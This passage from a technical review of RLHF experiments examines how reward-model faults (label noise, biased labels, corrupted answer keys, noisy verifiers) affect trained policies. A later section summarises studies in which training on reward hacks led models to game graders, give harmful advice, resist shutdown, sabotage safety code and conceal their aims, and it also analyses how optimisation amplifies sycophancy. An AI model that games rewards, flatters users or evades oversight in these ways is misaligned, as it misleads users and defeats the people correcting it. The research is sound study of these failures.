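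The design also does not fully isolate the effect of label noise. The policies had the same training settings but different KL divergences, and in most combinations the gold standard was itself a reward model trained on flipped labels. The correlations therefore describe what happens when two reward models disagree, regardless of which had cleaner data.

### What independent errors can and cannot do

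The simplest account of a noisy reward is that each response's score equals its gold score plus an independent random error. If both are normally distributed, a policy that gains one point of reward-model score gains, on average, a fixed fraction of a point in gold reward:

fraction = variance of gold scores / (variance of gold scores + variance of errors)

Wen and colleagues link this fraction to accuracy numerically. For normal variables, it also follows from a standard formula, fraction = sin²(π × (accuracy − ½)):

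| Reward-model accuracy | Share of the score gain that is real |
|---|---|
| 65% | 21% |
| 75% | 50% |
| 85% | 79% |
| 95% | 98% |

Errors of this kind reduce the gain in gold reward but never reverse it, because any positive fraction of a rising score also rises. A fall in gold reward must have another cause, such as errors concentrated in the highest-scoring responses.

Wen and colleagues found that gold scores hardly fell under heavy best-of-n selection when the gold standard was the reward model trained on unflipped labels. When the gold standard was the model trained with 15% of labels flipped, gold scores declined for nearly all the substitute reward models. Pairs of reward models with similar accuracy behaved differently, so accuracy did not predict which substitutes would lead to overoptimisation.

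Scoring five responses per prompt instead of two improved the prediction somewhat, raising accuracy's correlation with the ratio from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. The ECE of the reward model's predicted preferences barely correlated with the outcome (0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO). For best-of-n, this is because multiplying all the scores by ten, for example, would distort the predicted probabilities without changing which response scores highest.

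### How the loss grows with the noise rate

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured the effect of noise more directly, starting from clean labels. They trained T5-Large (770 million parameters) to summarise Reddit posts and to answer as a helpful assistant. An 11-billion-parameter T5-XXL reward model supplied the gold labels. They corrupted 5% to 50% of these labels and measured how often the gold reward model scored the trained policy's response above the starting policy's. They ran each condition with five to ten different seeds.

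Below 30% label noise, adding ten percentage points of wrong labels lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The trained policy still beat its starting point more than half the time at 45% noise, but less than half the time when the labels were completely random.

Flips at rate e multiply the information in close comparisons by (1 − 2e)², which fits this shape. The factor is 0.16 at 30% noise, 0.04 at 40% and 0.01 at 45%. A large dataset can make up for the early losses, but the remaining information falls by three quarters between 30% and 40% noise, and by three quarters again between 40% and 45%.

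Gao, Alon and Metzler tried three kinds of noise in the preference labels: uniform flips, flips that were more likely when the two responses had similar gold scores, and flips caused by adding a random error to each score. All three did similar harm at equal rates, and they concluded that the rate of noise matters more than its type. That conclusion covers only errors without a consistent direction, since none of the three kinds favours long, confident or agreeable responses.

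The experiment also used DPO, so it had no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. The KL penalty was the same at every noise level, but the KL divergence may have differed, so some of the drop in win rate may come from noisier runs staying closer to the starting model.

In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) ran a smaller test with the full pipeline. They trained one 3-billion-parameter reward model without added noise and another with 30% of its labels flipped, then used PPO to train a policy against each. On prompts that ask for help, the first policy had a win rate of 74.3% and the second 48.7%. These figures add up to more than 100%, so they cannot come from comparing the two policies directly. The paper generally has GPT-4 compare each policy's responses with reference answers.

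The gap of 26 points looks much larger than the results of Gao, Alon and Metzler would suggest for 30% noise. Part of the difference may come from noise already in the original HH-RLHF labels, which Zhang and colleagues put at roughly 20–30%. If their clean condition kept those labels, flipping another 30% at random would bring the total to about 38–42%, where the losses become steep. The same problem affects any study that adds noise to a human-labelled dataset, because the labels already contain some errors.

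Distance from the starting policy probably contributed too. The policy trained on the noisy reward model moved further, and its gold score, which came from a separate 6.9-billion-parameter reward model, declined late in training, so an earlier checkpoint might have done better. Shrinking reward differences would be expected to make a policy move less, so experimenters need to measure how far it moves rather than assume that noise holds it back.

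Accuracy on a standard benchmark would have shown little of the effect of flipping labels. In a separate test by Zhang and colleagues, reward models trained on HH-RLHF scored 66.5% on RewardBench with the original labels and 64.4% with 40% of them flipped. Accuracy on held-out HH-RLHF pairs fell more, from 68.1% to 60.0%.

### The "accuracy paradox" and the plateau

Two studies from 2024 seem to contradict the idea that a better reward model makes a better policy. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) saved reward models at many points during training, used them to train T5 policies to answer factual questions, and had three further reward models judge the answers' relevance, factuality and completeness. They report that in each task, the best policy came from a moderately accurate reward model rather than the most accurate one.

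The judges were not accurate enough to establish this. Their accuracies were 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%, while the best reward models reached 69%, 77% and 70%. When a judge and an equally accurate reward model disagree about a policy, there is no reason to trust the judge over the reward model. A policy trained on the most accurate reward model could therefore receive a lower score because the judge mistook its correct answers for errors.

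Chen and colleagues looked for the top-performing instances among many reward models, which also favours models of moderate accuracy. If accuracy had no effect and chance decided the ranking of ten reward models, the most accurate would come first only one time in ten, so a less accurate one would usually win. Repeated runs at each accuracy level would be needed to distinguish a real peak in performance from chance.

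Besides accuracy, reward models saved early and late in training can differ in the size and spread of their scores. Chen and colleagues found such differences between the best-performing reward models and the most accurate ones. Razin and colleagues argue that greater reward variance on the policy's own responses could explain why a policy improves faster with a less accurate reward model. The policies also ended at different KL divergences, although runs were stopped if their divergence passed a threshold.

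Unusually, Chen and colleagues define accuracy as correct classification on a test set rather than correct ranking of response pairs. One factuality model scored 64% after two training steps, which probably reflects the size of the larger class more than anything the model had learned. The experiment supports the modest claim that this kind of accuracy doesn't rank reward models correctly. Showing that less accuracy helps would require degrading only the accuracy of one good reward model and finding that the policy trained on it improves.

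Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024) found in *It Takes Two* that better reward models and better starting policies improved the finished policies' ratings up to a point, after which the ratings levelled off. They made ten reward models and ten starting policies from LLaMA2-7B by varying the amount of training data, and ran RLHF on every pairing. GPT-4 rated the finished policies' answers to 1,000 StackExchange questions on a scale from 1 to 10.

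A plateau is more plausible than a paradox, but it could have several causes. The reward models may have stopped improving on the responses that matter, the reinforcement-learning recipe may have reached its limit, or GPT-4's ten-point scale may have been too coarse to show further gains. Training a policy on the gold reward itself would help distinguish these causes by showing the highest score the recipe can reach. If that run also stopped at the plateau, the reward models would not be the cause.

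Lu and colleagues blame the reward model's poor judgement of the policy's own text. They paired responses from two policies of different quality and compared their best reward model's choices with those of human annotators. The reward model and the annotators disagreed on about 40% of pairs (the abstract gives 35%), although the model did well on ordinary test pairs. But without knowing how often annotators disagree with one another, we can't attribute the whole 40% to the reward model.

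Their next experiment is stronger evidence. They removed the prompts on which the reward model and the annotators disagreed, repeated the reinforcement learning with three seeds, and got a statistically significant improvement over training on the full set. A control that removed the same number of prompts at random would show how much of the gain came from changing the size of the training set.

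### Benchmark scores and PPO results

More recent work with stronger models also finds a plateau. In *RewardBench 2* (2025, published at ICLR 2026), Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues built a harder benchmark in which a reward model usually has to pick the one correct response out of four. They then tested whether scores on the benchmark predict results when the reward models are used.

Scores on the reward-model benchmark predicted how well reward models performed in best-of-n sampling. Across 113 reward models, each choosing among 16 responses from the same policy (Tülu 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning), the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with average performance on tasks such as mathematics, coding and factual questions.

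The PPO runs used 17 reward models and started from the same policy, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. A DPO version of that policy averaged 60.3. Reward models with low benchmark scores tended to produce worse policies, but all the reasonably good ones, with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5, produced policies about as good as the DPO version.

Policy performance dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different model lineage than the policy, despite the reward model's high benchmark score. This happened, for example, when a reward model built on Llama Instruct trained a Tülu policy. A mismatch between the reward model's training prompts and those used in PPO also lowered performance. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to use a top reward model's training recipe on their own starting model instead of downloading the reward model itself.

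Reward-model faults may still do harm within the flat stretch. Malik and colleagues report each reward model's best intermediate checkpoint across several training settings, so the run in the worked example above that collapses to zero would still be counted at its peak of 1.09. Choosing the best checkpoint shows what a careful developer could achieve with each reward model, but it hides overoptimisation and narrows the measured gap between good and bad reward models. The reward models also differed in base model, data and training settings, so the result is a correlation and doesn't isolate the effect of any one fault.

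### When the error has a direction

A reward model can score well on all these tests and still favour one kind of bad answer. The best-studied case is sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's apparent beliefs even when they are false. If 5% of test pairs involve a user with a false belief and the reward model gets every one of them wrong, its accuracy falls by at most five points.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when optimisation makes this worse. They start from the formula for the optimal policy, π₀ · exp(r/β) / Z. (They write β for the inverse of the penalty; the formulas here keep β as the penalty.) Let g be 1 if a response agrees with the false belief and 0 if it corrects it. The share of agreeing responses after training is the average of g · exp(r/β) under the starting policy, divided by Z. Z is itself the average of exp(r/β),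 so subtracting the original share leaves a covariance:

change in agreement = Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z

Agreement grows exactly when agreeing responses tend to carry more of the exponential weight. Because g takes only two values, the formula simplifies to

change in agreement = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the share of agreeing responses before training, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting responses. Suppose a user writes, "Sunlight reaches us instantly, doesn't it?" The starting policy agrees 30% of the time, and the reward model scores every agreeing response half a point higher. With β at 0.25, agreement rises to 76%. The factor p(1 − p) explains why a policy that is already sure of the facts changes less. From a starting share of 1%, the same bias takes agreement to about 7%.

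Comparing the average rewards of corrections and agreeing responses predicts whether training will raise or lower agreement only when optimisation is weak. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 90% of agreeing responses score 0.5 and the other 10% score 2. Corrections then have the higher average, 1 against 0.65. At β = 1, training reduces agreement from 30% to 26%. With stronger optimisation, agreement rises instead, to 31% at β = 0.5 and 71% at β = 0.25, because the exponential weighting increasingly favours the few responses that score 2.

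Shapira and colleagues prove a matching result for best-of-n, where the weight depends on a response's rank. In the same example, choosing the best of two responses lowers agreement to 13%, but choosing the best of 64 raises it to 86%. An experimenter who tested only weak optimisation would conclude that the reward model discourages sycophancy.

Shapira and colleagues trace reward models' bias towards agreement to annotators who favour it. The reward model learns the annotators' preference as if it were quality, and optimisation then amplifies the bias. Earlier evidence that RLHF increases sycophancy was mostly observational and could not separate the labels' effect from the algorithm's, so the team injected bias into preference data in several ways and measured the resulting reward gaps across models and datasets. Gaps in favour of agreement were common, and their direction predicted how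 behaviour drifted in the configurations tested.

To test for this kind of fault, the controlled experiment needs a third set of labels besides the clean and randomly flipped ones. This set has the same number of flips as the random one, but all of them favour the response that agrees with the user. If the directed flips produce more sycophancy than the random ones at equal KL, the direction of the errors is responsible rather than their number. The experimenter should report the rate of agreement with false beliefs separately, since an average gold score over all prompts could hide the change.

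### What a gold reward model cannot show

In most of these experiments, a gold reward model replaced human judgement, and it has faults of its own. If the gold and trained reward models both overrate long answers, a policy that learns to ramble will score well on both, even though people would see no improvement. The risk is greatest when the two models are similar, as in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, where every reward model started from the same Llama model and was trained on largely the same pairs.

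The gold reward model also becomes less reliable as the policy moves further from its starting point. If the gold score falls late in training, the policy could have become worse, or the gold model could be misjudging unfamiliar text.

Gold labels probably make the clean condition look better than it would with human labels. A gold reward model scores a response the same way every time and applies one standard to every prompt, whereas people disagree with one another and sometimes with their own earlier ratings. Given enough labels, another reward model may also match the gold model almost perfectly, but nobody knows whether any reward model could match human judgement that closely.

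These experiments are therefore better evidence about which labels do more harm than about how much harm people would notice. Repeating the scoring with a gold model from another family would expose some of the shared errors. Human annotators would need about 2,400 judgements instead of 144,000 if they checked only the most important comparison, between the clean policy and the most corrupted one at a single matched KL.

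## Testing generalisation to unfamiliar prompts and tasks

A policy trained on a faulty reward may do badly on unfamiliar prompts only because it does worse on all prompts. An experimenter therefore needs scores on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts to find out whether the fault also weakens generalisation. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, subtract the score on unfamiliar prompts from the score on familiar ones and call the difference the generalisation gap.

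The scores below are invented. All four trained policies share a starting policy and a training recipe, and differ only in the reward.

| Policy (invented scores) | Familiar prompts | Unfamiliar prompts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 50% | 40% | 10 points |
| Clean reward | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| Reward with fault A | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Reward with fault B | 68% | 50% | 18 points |
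| Reward with fault C | 55% | 52% | 3 points |

Fault A costs ten points on both kinds of prompt and leaves the gap unchanged. Fault B costs the same ten points on unfamiliar prompts but only two on familiar ones, so it does most of its damage where a test on familiar prompts would miss it. Fault C produces the smallest gap in the table, yet its policy is eight points worse on unfamiliar prompts than the one trained on the clean reward. The quantity that isolates weaker generalisation is the extra harm on unfamiliar prompts:

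extra harm = (clean − faulty, on unfamiliar prompts) − (clean − faulty, on familiar prompts)

It is zero for fault A, eight points for fault B and minus seven for fault C.

Extra harm is hard to measure precisely because it combines four scores. With 1,000 prompts of each kind, a score near 60% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and combining four doubles that to about 3.1. Fault B's extra harm would still be large enough to detect, but it would take nearly 10,000 prompts of each kind for an extra harm of two points to be twice its standard error. Giving both policies the same prompts reduces the number needed, because the policies tend to fail on the same prompts. Larger test sets don't remove differences between training runs, so the experimenter still needs several training seeds.

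Whether a fault does more harm on unfamiliar prompts can also depend on the scale used to measure the harm. If a fault lowers accuracy from 90% to 80% on familiar prompts and from 50% to 40% on unfamiliar ones, accuracy falls by ten percentage points on both, but the error rate doubles on the familiar prompts and rises by a fifth on the unfamiliar ones. Experimenters should choose the scale before they see the results.

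### What RLHF does when the reward stays the same

The historical baseline is Kirk and colleagues' comparison of supervised fine-tuning, RLHF with PPO, and best-of-16 sampling, all built on LLaMA 7B, a model from early 2023. They varied the training method but not the quality of the reward model.

For summarisation, the policies were trained on Reddit posts, and the unfamiliar test used news articles. Instruction following had two unfamiliar tests: AlpacaEval, a mixed set of instructions from public datasets, and a harder set in which each prompt asked for several steps in sequence. GPT-4 judged how often each policy's response beat a reference answer.

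RLHF beat supervised fine-tuning on every test, familiar or not. However, all three methods had similar gaps on news articles and on AlpacaEval, and RLHF lost clearly less than supervised fine-tuning only on the multi-step instructions. When GPT-4 compared the policies' responses directly, RLHF's advantage over supervised fine-tuning grew by about 3.5 points from familiar instructions to AlpacaEval, a difference that did not show up in the gaps. Lambert's statement that RLHF generalises far better therefore fits the hardest shift in this experiment better than the easier ones.

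The size of each gap also depends on the reference answers. If the references for news articles were weaker than those for Reddit posts, every policy would win more often on news, and its gap would shrink. Comparing policies on the same two test sets avoids most of this problem, but the problem remains when the gaps come from different test sets.

Best-of-16 sampling can help show whether a drop in performance on unfamiliar prompts comes from the reward model or the underlying policy, because, unlike PPO, it applies the reward model to those prompts. Kirk and colleagues found that best-of-16 and the supervised policy it sampled from had the same generalisation gap on summarisation. The reward model ranked 75.8% of Reddit pairs and 71.6% of news pairs correctly, but annotators also agreed less often on the news pairs, so the reward model may have lost no ability. Kirk and colleagues conclude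 that the drop came from the underlying policy. An experimenter who suspects a reward fault can repeat this check by measuring both reward-model accuracy and policy performance on the unfamiliar prompts.

RLHF also made the policy's responses more alike. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts and measured variety in wording, meaning and logical content. RLHF substantially reduced variety in wording and meaning, but not in logical content. Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike. Raising the KL penalty, which should have kept the policy closer to its more varied starting point, lowered both performance and variety.

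Loss of variety matters when a test allows several attempts. Suppose one policy has a 50% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, while another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both score 50% on a single attempt. With eight attempts, the varied policy solves at least 99% of the problems, while the other still solves only half. A comparison of clean and faulty rewards should therefore state how many attempts each policy had.

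To test reward faults with this design, researchers would need to train another reward model on a corrupted copy of the Reddit preferences, then use it in another PPO run. Evaluating the resulting policy on the news articles would then show whether the fault's harm extends beyond Reddit posts, provided the gold reward is also reliable on news.

More recent theory does not fill this gap. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) prove an upper bound on the difference between a policy's performance on its training prompts and on new prompts from the same source. Under certain conditions, the bound shrinks with the square root of the number of training prompts, so quadrupling the prompts halves it. The proof assumes that training uses the true reward and that this reward is a linear function of fixed features of the prompt and response.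 If a faulty reward met the same conditions, the proof would guarantee only that a policy that earns undeserved reward on its training prompts would also earn it on new ones.

### Noisy preference labels and new comparisons

In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) did vary the labels. They studied DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which replace DPO's logistic loss with a squared loss and a hinge loss. None of the three uses a separate reward model, so the results apply to noisy preferences but not to what happens when training pushes a policy towards responses that a reward model overrates.

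Im and Li's theory covers prompts with two possible one-token answers. The first answer is better on half the prompts, and the second is better on the other half. The network turns each prompt into a list of d numbers, called an embedding, which can be pictured as a point on a sphere. Im and Li assume that the two kinds of prompt form two clusters on that sphere, each centred on its own direction. A number γ describes how tightly the points gather around the centre of their cluster.

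They consider two kinds of noise. One flips each label with the same probability e. The other draws each label at random from a preference that they have moved towards an even split, so most of the wrong labels fall on close comparisons. The main result for uniform flips says that training tolerates noise up to a flip rate of about

½ − C · ((2 + γ) / γ) · √(log N / N)

where N is the number of labelled examples and C is an unspecified constant. Below that rate, with high probability, the share of new comparisons that the policy ranks wrongly is at most

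c · exp(−dγ² / (5(2 + γ)))

where c is another constant. The flip rate doesn't appear in this second formula. As long as noise stays below the threshold, the guarantee is as strong for noisy labels as for clean ones.

The guarantee's usefulness depends heavily on γ. With 512 dimensions, the exponential factor is 0.47 when γ is 1/8, which is too large to guarantee much, and less than 1 in 20,000 when γ is 1/2. The threshold also depends on γ. For the same number of examples, it is 8.5 times further below one half when γ is 1/8 than when γ is 2. Offsetting that difference would take about 72 times as many examples, ignoring the slowly changing logarithm.

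The proof also requires that the two clusters point in sufficiently different directions and that training stop early, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its initial value. Im and Li argue that early stopping is realistic because developers usually fine-tune for a limited number of steps to avoid overfitting. Stopping early also excludes the stage at which a large model would memorise individual wrong labels. They checked the geometry on Llama-3.1-8B, where embeddings had nearly equal lengths and an average cosine similarity of 0.96 to the centre of their cluster. These figures suggest that the clusters are tight, but they do not show that the embeddings follow the exact distribution the proof assumes.

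In simulations with 512-dimensional data, Im and Li varied γ, the number of examples and the flip rate, and averaged 100 runs for each setting. Accuracy stayed high under moderate noise when the clusters were tight, but fell at lower flip rates when they were loose. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of statements, each built to test for one trait in a language model. The centres of the two clusters were 5.1 units apart in the set about a desire to remove safety precautions, and 18.3 units apart in the set about willingness to make a kind of bargain with agents one cannot communicate with. With all three losses, accuracy stayed high at higher flip rates on the better-separated set.

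The same pattern appeared across models. An instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B separated the clusters most widely and withstood noise best, while the smaller Llama-3.2-3B did worst on both. The models also differ in size and training, so this comparison shows only a correlation. In the simulations, Im and Li changed cluster shape directly, which gives stronger evidence that it matters.

All the real-data tests used the 10% of statements that Im and Li had held out from the same set, so they show how noise affects new examples of a familiar kind. Testing unfamiliar prompts would mean training on one trait and testing on another, or changing the form of the question.

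Noisy labels might still widen the gap in error rates between familiar and unfamiliar prompts. They move the boundary between the two answers, and a small movement changes few answers on prompts far from it. Suppose familiar prompts lie on average three standard deviations from the boundary and unfamiliar ones only one, with equal numbers on each side. Moving the boundary by half a standard deviation raises the error rate from 0.1% to 0.3% on familiar prompts, but from 15.9% to 18.8% on unfamiliar ones. The fault would look harmless in a test on held-out familiar prompts. An experimenter can look for this risk before training by comparing how well separated the two answers are on familiar and on unfamiliar prompts.

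### Wrong answer keys with Qwen and Llama

Later evidence on harder tasks comes from reinforcement learning with verifiers instead of learned reward models. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models with GRPO on mathematics, science and graph problems. They corrupted the reference answers for up to 90% of the training problems and tested the policies on separate benchmarks. For example, after training on mathematics, they used MATH-500 to test mathematics and SCP-Hard to test transfer to science.

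Unlike random label noise, the corrupted answer key replaces the correct answer on each affected problem with the wrong answer that the model gave most often. If the policy solves such a problem 40% of the time and gives its most common wrong answer 20% of the time, the corrupted key gives no reward for the correct responses and full reward for that wrong answer. The key stays the same throughout training, so a policy can memorise it.

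With up to 30% of the answers corrupted, most combinations of model and subject performed about as well as with a correct answer key. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with as much as 70% corrupted. Llama models got worse in both subjects from 50%, and so did Qwen models on graph problems, which are rarer in pretraining text. For Llama in mathematics, the training reward rose along almost the same curve at every level of corruption, which means it was fitting the wrong answers nearly as easily as the right ones.

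Qwen's tolerance of a mostly wrong answer key has at least two possible explanations. At 70% corruption, about 600 of the 2,048 training problems still have correct answers. The same sound methods help with many of those problems, whereas the wrong answers come from various mistakes and may have little in common. Alternatively, training may draw out skills Qwen already had, almost regardless of which answers it rewards. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier work in which random or incorrect rewards sometimes matched correct ones. Corrupting every answer would help distinguish between the explanations, because any remaining gain could not come from correct answers.

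Rahman and colleagues use "generalisation" for any improvement on separate benchmarks, whether in the trained subject or another. Their findings therefore mostly concern the overall level of performance. The difference matters in another of their experiments, which trained models on only eight mathematics problems with correct answers:

| Model | Steps until training reward levelled off | Gain on MATH-500 | Gain on SCP-Hard | Science gain as a share of mathematics gain |
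|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 points | 10.5 points | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 points | 7.0 points | 22% |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 points | 3.9 points | 36% |

On these two benchmarks, Llama carried over about the same share of its gain to science as the mathematics-trained Qwen model did, although Rahman and colleagues describe Llama's improvement as confined to the subject it trained on. Llama simply learned less from the eight problems. Models whose training reward levelled off quickly tended to be less robust to corrupted answers, so a pilot run with uncorrupted answers might give early warning of this weakness.

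To explain the difference between the models, Rahman and colleagues used another language model to judge whether each response's reasoning supported its final answer. In mathematics, Llama's correct answers often came with reasoning that didn't support them. Llama's responses were also more varied than Qwen's, which complicates the idea that loss of variety causes poor generalisation. Variety helped predict success only when the researchers counted responses with sound reasoning.

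The researchers then tried to repair Llama before reinforcement learning began. Some versions received further pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Some were trained on worked solutions with full reasoning, and others on the same problems with the reasoning removed. When 70% of the answer key was corrupted, the version trained on both the mathematical text and the full reasoning did best.

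Under 70% reward corruption, only versions that had received the additional mathematical text improved. The improvement was modest without training on full reasoning, and full reasoning without the text brought no meaningful improvement. These results do not support the abstract's claim that training on full reasoning is necessary for learning from weak supervision. When rewards were wrong, prior knowledge of the subject appears to have mattered more than the form of the worked solutions.

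This experiment also addresses a weakness in the comparison of Qwen with Llama. The main experiments used base versions of Qwen and an instruction-tuned Llama, gave each model problems matched to its ability, and built each corrupted key from that model's own mistakes. This experiment removes many of those differences by preparing a single Llama model in different ways.

### Noise in mathematics and losses elsewhere

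Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, tested whether verifier noise during mathematics training damages unrelated abilities. By default, their simulated noise marks 10% of wrong answers as right and 20% of right answers as wrong. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and gave it four general multiple-choice tests: MMLU (academic subjects), ARC-Challenge (school science), HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) and GPQA (graduate-level science).

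| Policy | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 60.7 | 73.9 | 55.0 | 28.4 |
| Clean rewards | 61.1 | 73.9 | 55.9 | 29.1 |
| Noisy rewards, uncorrected | 50.0 | 43.9 | 33.9 | 19.4 |
| Noisy rewards, backward correction | 60.8 | 73.8 | 55.6 | 28.8 |
| Noisy rewards, forward correction | 61.3 | 74.2 | 56.1 | 29.2 |

Mathematics training with uncorrected noise lowered accuracy on ARC-Challenge by 30 points. Clean training left the general scores almost unchanged, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause the losses. Both corrections brought all four scores back to within half a point of the clean run. The results do not include error bars or the noise rates for this test, and with results for only one model, it is unclear how often such a collapse would occur.

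The noisy policy scored 19.4% on GPQA, below the 25% or so expected from guessing among four options. Some of its errors may therefore be failures to answer in the required form rather than gaps in knowledge. An experimenter could tell the two apart by counting unreadable answers separately, or by comparing the probabilities that the policy assigns to the four options.

Rahman and colleagues, by contrast, found little harm to most models at up to 30% corruption. Their selection of problems may explain part of the difference, because they kept only those that the model solved at least once, but not every time, in 16 attempts. On a problem that the policy never solves, a clean verifier gives every response zero reward, so GRPO makes no reward-based update. If the verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers at random, there is a 57% chance that at least one response in a group of eight (the size Cai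 and colleagues used) will be wrongly rewarded.

GRPO's normalisation then enlarges the mistake. When one of eight wrong responses gets a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, that response's advantage is about 2.6 instead of 0.9. These updates may push the policy in different directions, so it need not learn any particular wrong habit, but many of them could still move it far from its starting point. This explanation is untested, but reporting KL divergence for the clean and noisy runs, and repeating both without the unsolvable problems, would test it.

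The corrections work by undoing the verifier's average errors. Let f be the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts and m the share of right answers that it rejects. The backward correction replaces each observed reward with

(observed reward − f) / (1 − f − m)

At the default rates, an accepted answer receives 1.29 and a rejected one −0.14, so right answers average 1 and wrong answers average 0, as they would with a perfect verifier. The forward correction needs only m. It multiplies the update by m (here 0.2) for an accepted answer and by m − 1 (here −0.8) for a rejected one. Right answers then have an average weight of zero and wrong ones an average of −0.7, so the policy learns mainly by making wrong answers less likely.

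The experiment does not prove that knowing the error rates restored the scores. Cai and colleagues point out that GRPO's usual normalisation would cancel either correction, because it removes any constant shift or scaling of the rewards. They therefore stopped dividing by the group's standard deviation in the corrected runs but not in the uncorrected ones, so the two conditions differ in normalisation as well as in the correction. A noisy run with the new normalisation but no estimated error rates would show which change protected the general abilities.

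The numerical losses are only suggestive for RLHF, because a reward model would rarely make independent errors on similar responses. But an experimenter who compares clean and corrupted reward models could easily add tests of abilities that neither model scored.

### Whether exploiting a reward changes other conduct

When verifier errors are exploitable rather than random, a policy can reliably earn undeserved reward from them, and learning to do so might change its behaviour beyond that particular exploit. Tests of ability would miss such a change, since a policy can behave worse while remaining competent.

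Taylor and colleagues (2025) studied this in *School of Reward Hacks*. They wrote more than a thousand examples in which an assistant meets the literal criteria of an evaluation method without doing the task well. The tasks were short and harmless, such as writing a poem or a simple function. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B on these examples.

The models went on to exploit evaluations in new settings, for example by choosing less knowledgeable graders when they could. GPT-4.1 also misbehaved in ways unrelated to grading, including giving users harmful advice and trying to avoid being shut down. The training examples contained nothing harmful, so the model could not have copied this broader misbehaviour directly from them.

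Taylor and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train models to imitate prewritten exploits. The training used no reward model or verifier. In reinforcement learning, a policy has to produce an exploit before the reward can reinforce it, and the reward usually reinforces honest work in the same batch too. The researchers call their evidence preliminary and ask for more realistic tasks and training methods.

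In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) used a setup closer to ordinary development. They chose coding tasks from Anthropic's own training because a policy could obtain the reward without solving the problem. They first gave a pretrained model information about such exploits, through additional training documents or in the prompt, and then applied reinforcement learning. The policy learned to exploit the tasks and also behaved worse on unrelated tests.

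In one of those tests, the policy tried to sabotage code for AI safety research in 12% of attempts. In another, half of its responses to questions about its goals contained reasoning about how to appear well behaved while concealing other aims. Preventing the policy from exploiting the coding tasks also prevented the wider misconduct, which supports a causal link between the two.

In a further experiment, the training prompt described exploitation as acceptable. The policy still learned to exploit the tasks, but most of the misconduct elsewhere disappeared. The misconduct therefore depended on how the prompt framed exploitation as well as on the faulty reward. Experimenters who compare clean and exploitable rewards should keep the instructions identical. They should also record how often each policy uses the exploit, because a reward fault that the policy never discovers cannot test this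 effect.

The choice of unfamiliar tasks also matters. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave the policy conventional RLHF safety training on chat-style prompts. It then behaved well in chat-style tests but continued to misbehave in tasks where it acted over several steps, so an evaluation made only of conversations would have missed the problem. Training on a wider range of prompts reduced the misbehaviour.

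It is unclear how often this would happen in a typical run, because the researchers selected vulnerable tasks and told the model about the exploits in advance, which makes exploitation much more likely. The undeserved reward also came from automatic checks on code, not a learned reward model. Deliberately defeating a check may teach a policy something different from writing the long or flattering answers that a reward model overrates.

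Testing this for RLHF would require a reward model with a known exploitable error, such as the preference for agreeing with users that Shapira and colleagues studied. The experimenter would train one policy with the flawed reward model and another with a repaired copy, confirm that only the first had learned to exploit the error, and compare their behaviour on tasks where agreeing with the user brings no advantage.

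## Testing whether the model's confidence still matches its accuracy

Preference training can make a policy overconfident in two ways. Optimising a reward can raise confidence faster than accuracy even when the reward has no faults, an effect researchers call sharpening. A faulty reward model can also give confident language a higher score and so train the policy to sound sure.

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites Kadavath and colleagues (2022) and OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) as evidence that RLHF-trained models tend to be overconfident, possibly because of sharpening. Neither of these earlier works varied the quality of the reward model, so they can't show how much a reward-model fault contributes to overconfidence.

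### Sharpening in numbers

Suppose a policy answers questions with two possible answers, A and B, and gives A a probability of 60%. A is right on 60% of these questions, so the policy is perfectly calibrated. Annotators who can't check the answer mostly choose the more likely one, and 90% prefer A. That preference corresponds to a reward gap of 2.20 between A and B. Randomly flipping 20% of the labels shrinks the gap to 1.05.

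When β is 1, the optimal policy multiplies A's starting odds of 1.5 by exp(2.20), or about 9, which raises A's probability to 93%. The shrunken gap raises it to only 81%. A is right 60% of the time in both cases, so random noise reduces the overconfidence from 33 percentage points to 21.

This derivation depends on conditions that real training often breaks. Rescaling the scores to a common spread brings the gap back to 2.20, and GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation has the same effect. In a large group where 60% of the responses give A, each A response has an advantage of about 0.8 and each B response about −1.2, whatever the size of the gap.

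*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that without a KL penalty, the optimal policy gives all its probability to the highest-scoring response. Noise that preserves the ranking of responses can then only slow the policy's approach to 100% probability on that response.

Noise can also reverse the ranking on some questions, for example when the reward model memorises wrong labels:

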